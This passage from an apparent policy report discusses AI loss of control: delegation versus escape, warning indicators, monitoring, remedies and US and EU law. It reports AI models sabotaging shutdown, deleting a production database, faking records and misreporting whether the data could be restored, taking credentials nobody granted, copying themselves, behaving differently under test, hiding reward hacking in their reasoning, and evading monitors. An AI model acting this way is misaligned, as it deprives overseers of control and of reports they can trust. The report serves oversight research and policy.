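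The figure of 50 a week comes from Anthropic, where AI already filters about 100,000 flags each week, so 5,000 more would add only 5%. A backlog would therefore build up for human reviewers only if the filters passed the new flags on. If the filters didn't, reviewers would have a short queue and wouldn't know that anything was wrong.

Reviewers also wouldn't have to read all 5,000 before acting. If the first few dozen described the same attack, the company could pause the agents at once and spend the following weeks working out what the agents had changed. So the backlog is a better estimate of how long it would take to understand an incident than to stop one.

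A company could also shorten the queue by letting AI agents resolve flags themselves. Its response times would improve, but only because it had handed over more of the review. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that companies report such cases separately.

### Who makes the decisions?

Pistillo and colleagues also suggest that companies disclose which decisions they will keep for people. These might include starting large training runs, deploying models internally and shutting agents down. Removing items from this list year after year would be a very clear sign of delegation. An unchanged list would be weaker evidence that people remain in control, because they can keep the right to decide and still approve whatever agents recommend.

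To check for this, a company would plant flawed proposals among the ones its agents submit and measure what share of the flawed ones people reject. It would also need to measure the share of sound proposals they reject, to see whether they can tell the difference. A manager who rejected 90% of all proposals without examining any would still reject about 90% of the flawed ones.

Companies would also disclose any case in which an agent made a decision explicitly reserved for people. Unless it was an accident, such a case would be evidence of escape more than of delegation, because the company had not handed that decision over.

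Company-wide averages can hide a handover that is already complete in one area. Suppose agents lead every task in one of a company's 50 equally sized research projects and none in the others. Only 2% of the company's work would be AI-led, but that one project might have very little human direction. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to flag such projects and report how much computing power agents can use for experiments without approval. An agent that chooses its own research questions has much more influence if it also has the computing power to pursue them.

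All these measures concern AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues' society-wide account predicts other signs, such as a falling share of income going to wages, governments that depend less on taxes from workers, and citizens who find it harder to get an automated decision reversed. Economists already track the first two, but both could change for reasons unrelated to AI. The third is more relevant because it concerns whether people can still correct the system.

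### Seven indicators of an escape

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose warning signs that mostly concern escape. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Their method comes from intelligence analysts, who developed it during the Cold War to anticipate threats such as missile launches. Analysts list what an enemy might do before an attack, then look for evidence of those actions. The table shows how each of the institute's seven indicators for AI bears on the two accounts.

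| Indicator | What people might observe | Which account it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permissions, data leaving the company | Escape |
| Self-preservation | An agent avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | Escape |
| Scheming | Missing or inconsistent reasoning, invented justifications | Escape |
| Deception | Different behaviour in tests and in real use | Mostly escape |
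| Manipulation | An agent treats susceptible users differently | Both, since manipulated users may grant it authority |
| Goal misgeneralisation | An agent that did well in training pursues the wrong aim in new situations | Both |
| Model and behaviour drift | A gradual decline in truthfulness or compliance with safety rules | Both |

Unauthorised resource acquisition is probably the most practical of these signs to watch for, because companies can find it in ordinary network and access logs without having to work out an agent's goals.

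Resistance to shutdown is more alarming but harder to interpret. Palisade Research tested whether models would let a computer shut down in the middle of a task. In the initial trials, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100. When the researchers made it clearer that shutdown took priority, some models sabotaged it less often but didn't stop entirely. This suggests the models were at least partly trying to finish their task, because an agent determined to survive would have little reason to care how clear the instruction was.

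Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sometimes infer too much about motives. They see rudimentary self-preservation in the behavior of Replit's agent, which, after deleting the production database, created over 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data. But the fake records were also a way to make the database pass its checks, and the agent may simply have been mistaken about restoring the data.

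The warning scale runs from level 0, where nobody has observed any of the indicators, to level 5, where control mechanisms have failed and harm is spreading. At level 1, the indicators appear only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across several incidents. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

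Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say which level currently applies, and their examples would make it hard to choose one. They report three indicators in the Replit deletion, which also involved concealment and measurable harm. It therefore meets every level 4 criterion except being widespread, but as an isolated incident it belongs at level 2.

The paper distinguishes losing control *to* AI, as people gradually give up their agency, from losing control *of* AI, as a system gets round its safeguards. These correspond closely to the delegation and escape accounts. But all seven indicators concern what AI systems do, and none measures what people can still do without them, so a company could hand every decision to well-behaved agents and remain at level 0.

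### When good news is misleading

As people delegate more to AI agents, output rises, costs fall and reviewers report fewer problems. Often these are real productivity gains. But reviewers could be reporting fewer problems because the agents have improved or because the reviewers have stopped noticing mistakes, and ordinary performance figures don't show which.

Mistakes are easier to miss where few people are looking. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give the example of an AI system that distributes humanitarian aid. It could improve its average delivery time by neglecting people who are hard to reach, and in a country with little independent monitoring this could go on for a long time. Officials who saw only the delivery times might even expand the system's role.

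Good behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence of alignment if agents can recognise tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being evaluated. Suppose 10% of models are misaligned and aligned models always pass a test. If misaligned models notice the test and pass it 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that a model is misaligned only from 10% to about 9%. If they didn't notice the test and passed only 20% of the time, a pass would lower the chance to about 2%.

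Developers can sometimes get round this by reading what a model writes as it reasons, but they can also damage this evidence. In October 2026, Google described a small training run, separate from any model it released, that penalised the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage reporting that terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

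Cheating had probably increased, but anyone who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who read the full reasoning would still have found nearly two thirds of the hacks, so the reasoning had become less reliable as evidence but was still useful.

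Written reasoning could also become less informative without any such penalty. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) describes "recurrent depth", a technique that lets OpenAI's Astra model work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. If agents can do more of their planning this way, finding no written plan will be less reassuring.

### Which signs come early enough to act on?

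An agent that copies itself or resists shutdown may already be hard to stop. In OpenAI's DNS incident, people stopped the run about two hours and 48 minutes after the agent acted. The self-copying agent that Air and colleagues tested spread to servers in three countries in slightly less time, though the targets were deliberately easy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by level 4, dangerous systems may already be in wide use and may act faster than people can respond.

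Attempts to obtain credentials, open unexpected connections or switch off monitoring are more useful signs, because an agent would usually need to do some of these things before it could survive on its own. The earliest sign would be a plan in the agent's written reasoning, which monitors could read before the agent acted on it. But people can't rely on this sign, because penalties and new techniques can leave less of a model's reasoning in writing.

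An early sign doesn't help if nobody acts on it, as happened with OpenAI's June alert about the agents' message board. Intelligence analysts try to avoid this by planning their response to a warning before it arrives. Companies could do the same by deciding, for example, that if an agent uses a credential nobody gave it, they will pause it until someone has investigated.

Detection may still be weaker than containment. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do.

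Signs of delegation usually leave more time to respond. A company could test its reviewers with planted flaws every few months and notice a decline while it still employed people who knew how to do the work. If it waited until its staff could no longer do their jobs without AI, it might need years to train replacements. But a falling detection rate causes no immediate trouble, so managers have little reason to slow down profitable work.

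Planted-flaw tests would be worth running even for a company that worried only about escape. Reviewers who miss a backdoor that their own security team planted would probably also miss one that an agent wrote for its own use.

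## What each account says should be done

Suppose a company plants flaws in its agents' work and finds that its human reviewers miss most of them. Someone worried about delegation would give the reviewers less to read and more practice at doing the work themselves. Someone worried about escape would be more likely to add another AI monitor or restrict what the agents can access. Either response could help, but the extra monitor would also hand more of the review to AI.

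### Decisions and disclosures

The most direct way to limit a handover is to decide in advance which decisions people will keep. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that policymakers draw up a common list of consequential decisions. It could include weakening the oversight of agents, choosing which version of a model to develop further, and retiring a model, as well as large training runs and releases. Keeping these decisions with people would interrupt the handover at the point where agents start to decide what happens as well as do the work.

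Waiting for these decisions takes up a larger share of the time as agents get faster. Suppose a company makes ten such decisions a year and each holds up the work for three days, so the delays take up about 8% of the year. If agents then did the work in between five times faster, the same delays would take up about 31% of the time, and managers would have a much stronger reason to shorten the list.

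There is little evidence yet on how well it works to reserve certain decisions for humans, because companies haven't made clear which decisions they would never delegate to AI. Listing those decisions also can't make people think for themselves. In Anthropic's experiment on research decisions, participants mostly chose the option their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour.

Pistillo and colleagues want the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to write a minimum standard for what companies report about delegating work to AI. Companies would report confidentially to government or in the safety reports that state laws already require, and outside assessors would check the figures. Disclosure doesn't stop a handover, but it could give governments a chance to act while a company still has staff who can take the work back. Reporting would take staff time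 and could expose trade secrets.

Voluntary arrangements have been less thorough. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through.

### Keeping reviewers alert and skilled

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to the agents and to the jobs of the people who oversee them. Developers could add friction at important moments. Before a high-stakes approval, for example, the software might prompt the reviewer to say what evidence would change their mind. It could also show several options instead of one recommendation, or let reviewers choose whether to see the AI's answer.

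Employers could enforce breaks, split the oversight of long tasks into shifts, and rotate people between work with AI and work without it. They could also make sure that whoever approves an agent's output doesn't benefit from approving it, and remove targets that reward reviewers for volume.

An employer could check whether people are still paying attention by looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues add two measures: whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's writing becomes more confident and easier to skim as its reviewer tires. That change in writing might mean the agent is adapting to weak oversight.

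These measures have drawbacks beyond the time they take. Tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge performance. If reviewers know that very short reviews look bad, they may just leave the window open longer. Early evidence also suggests that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

The evidence for the benefits is limited. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) notes that experiments are typically short laboratory studies and often examine human-AI interaction in general rather than oversight. A short experiment can show that people are less swayed by an AI's answer if they write down their own view first, but not whether they will still do this carefully after a year of approvals. Breaks, rotation and separate roles look more promising over long periods because they don't rely on a tired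 reviewer's judgement.

Requiring an agent to ask for approval more often could easily make oversight worse. A reviewer with two hours a day for approvals can spend ten minutes on each of 12 requests, but only 30 seconds on each of 240. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend specifying what the agent may do without asking, and letting it finish a sensible unit of work before a person reviews all the changes together.

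That second recommendation conflicts with the escape account, because reviewing work in batches leaves agents unsupervised for longer. Batch review also wouldn't have saved the database at PocketOS, which the agent deleted in nine seconds. A reasonable compromise is to require approval for each action that people can't undo and to review the rest in batches. This works only if the company knows which actions it can't undo, and PocketOS's founder didn't know that the agent could reach the live database.

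### Preserving influence over the economy and the state

Kulveit and colleagues describe a society-wide handover in which institutions stop listening to people because they no longer need them. To prevent this, people would need sources of influence that don't depend on their work. Better review inside companies wouldn't stop it.

One possibility is for workers to own shares in companies. In the earlier example of an automated economy, workers lose 22.5 units of income after tax, while the companies' owners receive 202.5. Workers could make up the whole loss by owning about 11% of the companies. Unlike a benefit, this income wouldn't depend on a new budget every year.

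But a government that no longer needed its citizens could confiscate their shares. Ownership would therefore need political protection, such as courts that can overrule the government and a right to have a person reconsider an automated decision. A state might also keep people in its police and armed forces. This would make services slower and more expensive, and the state might fall behind others that automated everything.

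The evidence for these measures is indirect. There is some historical evidence that governments listen more to people they depend on, but nobody has tried to preserve people's influence in an economy that hardly needs human work. Like other resistance to automation, the measures would probably have the best chance of succeeding early on.

### Stopping an escape

An escape requires several steps, so operators can try to interrupt it at several points. The table lists the main remedies and the 2026 evidence for each.

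| Remedy | What it interrupts | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better alignment training | An agent acquires an unintended aim | Research time, and a risk of teaching agents to hide misbehaviour | Newer Claude models attacked less often in Anthropic's reruns, but only after stating that the targets were simulated |
| Isolation | An agent finds a way out | Agents can't do work that needs outside access | OpenAI's sandboxes failed, while Anthropic believes that sealed tests would have prevented its incidents |
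| Monitoring | An agent acts without anyone noticing | Computing power, false alarms and delays | Monitors caught many harmful actions, but METR's researcher evaded Anthropic's with modest effort |
| Security | An agent gains credentials or copies itself | Slower access for staff | Two-person approval makes it harder for an agent to copy itself, but agents found exposed credentials elsewhere |
| Incident investigation | The same failure happens again | Staff time and embarrassing disclosures | Outside investigators corrected OpenAI's first explanation of what its agents wanted |
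| Shutdown powers | An agent keeps running after people object | Interrupted services | OpenAI stopped its tests, but later agents had already found material that earlier ones left behind |

Of these measures, only alignment training could remove an agent's reason to escape. Some people therefore expect it to make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would require, and that an agent flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail them. These are good reasons to keep oversight for now, though they don't rule out much better training methods later.

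Making AI agents completely trustworthy wouldn't solve the problem of delegation, because people would then have more reason to hand work to them. Isolating them wouldn't solve it either. An agent in a perfectly sealed network could still set its company's research priorities if managers asked it to.

AI monitors create a more direct conflict, since each one takes over some review that a person might have done. But companies can't realistically replace the monitors with people. Without AI filters, Anthropic's reviewers would have to read about 2,000 times as many flagged transcripts as they do now. A company can still keep enough skilled reviewers to test the monitors and investigate what they miss.

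Those tests matter because a monitor may have the same blind spots as the agent it checks. Pistillo and colleagues also point out that monitors that can block agents usually stop only one action at a time, so an agent can look for a way around the block. A company could pause the whole task after a few blocked attempts, but false alarms would then interrupt more legitimate work.

Delegation also makes shutdown powers harder to use. A company that switches off a research agent may lose a day's work, but switching off a model that runs hospital appointments or bank payments could harm many people. When US lawmakers proposed a shutdown power in July 2026, TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the problem of business continuity.

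The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would have officials consider the risk to critical infrastructure. It also suggests that services could switch to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version might share the fault, so an essential service would be safer if its staff could also run it without AI for a few days. Regular practice would preserve their skills and make a shutdown easier to order.

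### Narrow permissions

Limiting what agents can do helps against both dangers, because people hand over less authority and an agent that misbehaves has fewer tools. Stix and colleagues recommend this approach partly because tests of models' capabilities aren't yet mature enough to support systematic rules.

They suggest examining an agent's setting, resources, tools and permissions. For each tool, a company would ask whether the task requires it and what else the tool lets the agent do. At PocketOS, asking the second question might have led the founder to replace the token that could delete the database with one with fewer permissions.

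Narrow permissions make agents less useful and add to approval fatigue, because agents have to ask for access more often. Narrow permissions also can't stop an agent from acquiring access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did.

Companies will also be under pressure to widen permissions as agents improve. Stix and colleagues describe each change in an agent's abilities or access as another roll of the dice. If each change carried an independent 2% risk of a serious failure, 20 changes would carry a combined risk of about 33%. They doubt anyone could guarantee that a capable system would never malfunction, so they recommend several layers of protection, an emergency plan that is easy to carry out and, in some cases, not deploying the system.

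### Slowing down

Slower development could also help against both dangers. Legislators would have longer to write rules, and researchers would have longer to study alignment before agents became capable enough to escape permanently. Some people in the industry have called for it. Pistillo and colleagues cite *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, and Dario Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

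One argument against slowing AI development is that it would delay the benefits. California's main AI safety law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), mentions possible advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science. If slowing development delayed a cure by two years, people would die waiting for it.

Competition also limits how long one company can pause. A company six months ahead of its rivals can spend up to six months on extra safety work without falling behind. If it waits any longer on its own, a less careful company may overtake it. The same argument applies to countries, and is stronger if an early lead in AI becomes permanent. A pause might also achieve less than it seems to, because companies could stockpile chips and then advance very quickly when it ended.

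Supporters can answer the competition argument by proposing a limit that binds all the leading developers, but they would need a way to verify that everyone complied. Compliance would be especially hard to verify for work that companies do in secret on their own computers.

Slowing AI development would help less with delegation than with escape. Companies could keep handing work to the agents they already have, and their staff might become even more dependent on them in the extra time. A slowdown would help with delegation only if people used the time to build up review skills and democratic safeguards.

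A narrower option is to limit how far AI agents can develop their own successors, because delegation and misalignment could reinforce each other most there. In November 2026, California officials recommended giving the state power to cap such development, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). Companies could still improve models under human direction. But someone would have to decide how much human direction is enough, and a state can't enforce its limits on developers in other countries.

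### What the law covers

Three of the four sets of rules in the table address AI that companies use internally, and the fourth might apply to it. None limits how much authority people can gradually hand over to AI.

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Internal deployment | Gradual handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In use by companies that choose to sign it | Partly covered | Not limited |
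| California's SB 53 | In force | Covered | Not limited |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Covered | Not limited |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed, in a House committee | Unclear for unreleased models | Not limited |

The EU Code of Practice treats loss of control as a risk that companies must assess, and Pistillo and colleagues note that signatories have committed to sharing safety reports with the EU's AI Office. But the AI Act, which the code accompanies, mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. Its recitals exclude a model that its developer uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. An unreleased research model could therefore fall outside the rules.

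California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight. They must also send the state a summary of any assessments of those risks, by default every three months. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) connects the provision on oversight to growing concern about AI systems that evade safety controls.

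The law's definition of catastrophic risk fits delegation less well. It requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. A company that slowly loses the ability to do its own research would produce no such incident.

SB 53 could also miss some escapes. Companies must report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, but the Hugging Face attack injured nobody. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI might therefore have had no duty to report the attack under the law.

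New York's RAISE Act copies much of this approach. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists a nearly identical duty to manage risks from internal use. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version omits third-party audits and whistleblower protections, so outsiders will still depend heavily on what companies report about themselves.

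The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. A company could ask the department to reconsider, but would have to comply in the meantime or face fines of up to $20 million a day. The company would also have to preserve the model and the records of its activity.

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario broadly enough to include an agent that ignores instructions in any "high-stakes context". That could cover events much smaller than those Stix and colleagues count as loss of control, although the department's response would have to be proportionate. But the definition covers only AI that pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, so the bill wouldn't apply if a company deliberately gave an obedient agent too much authority.

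The AI kill switch bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers systems offered to third parties.

The bill leaves some room for argument on both points. It defines a covered system only by the cost of the computing power used to develop it, while the requirement to offer the technology to others is part of the definition of a covered company. A company that sells one qualifying model might therefore be responsible for its unreleased models too. The bill also excludes red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, but says it takes place in a controlled environment, which hardly describes an attack on another company's servers. However, it also excludes "other structured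 testing" without defining it, so Congress would need to clarify the wording if it wanted to cover a similar attack.

As of late November, the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken the state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would keep more protective state laws, but she had not yet published the revised text.

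Meanwhile, California may strengthen its own rules. Its November recommendations include independent testing during training, development and deployment, and a power to order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

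The recommendations also come closer than any of the four sets of rules to addressing gradual handover. Pistillo and colleagues report that the state's Government Operations Agency wants companies to disclose how autonomously AI carries out their research, much as Anthropic already does voluntarily. Regulators could then see how quickly companies are delegating research to AI, though not whether staff could take the work back.
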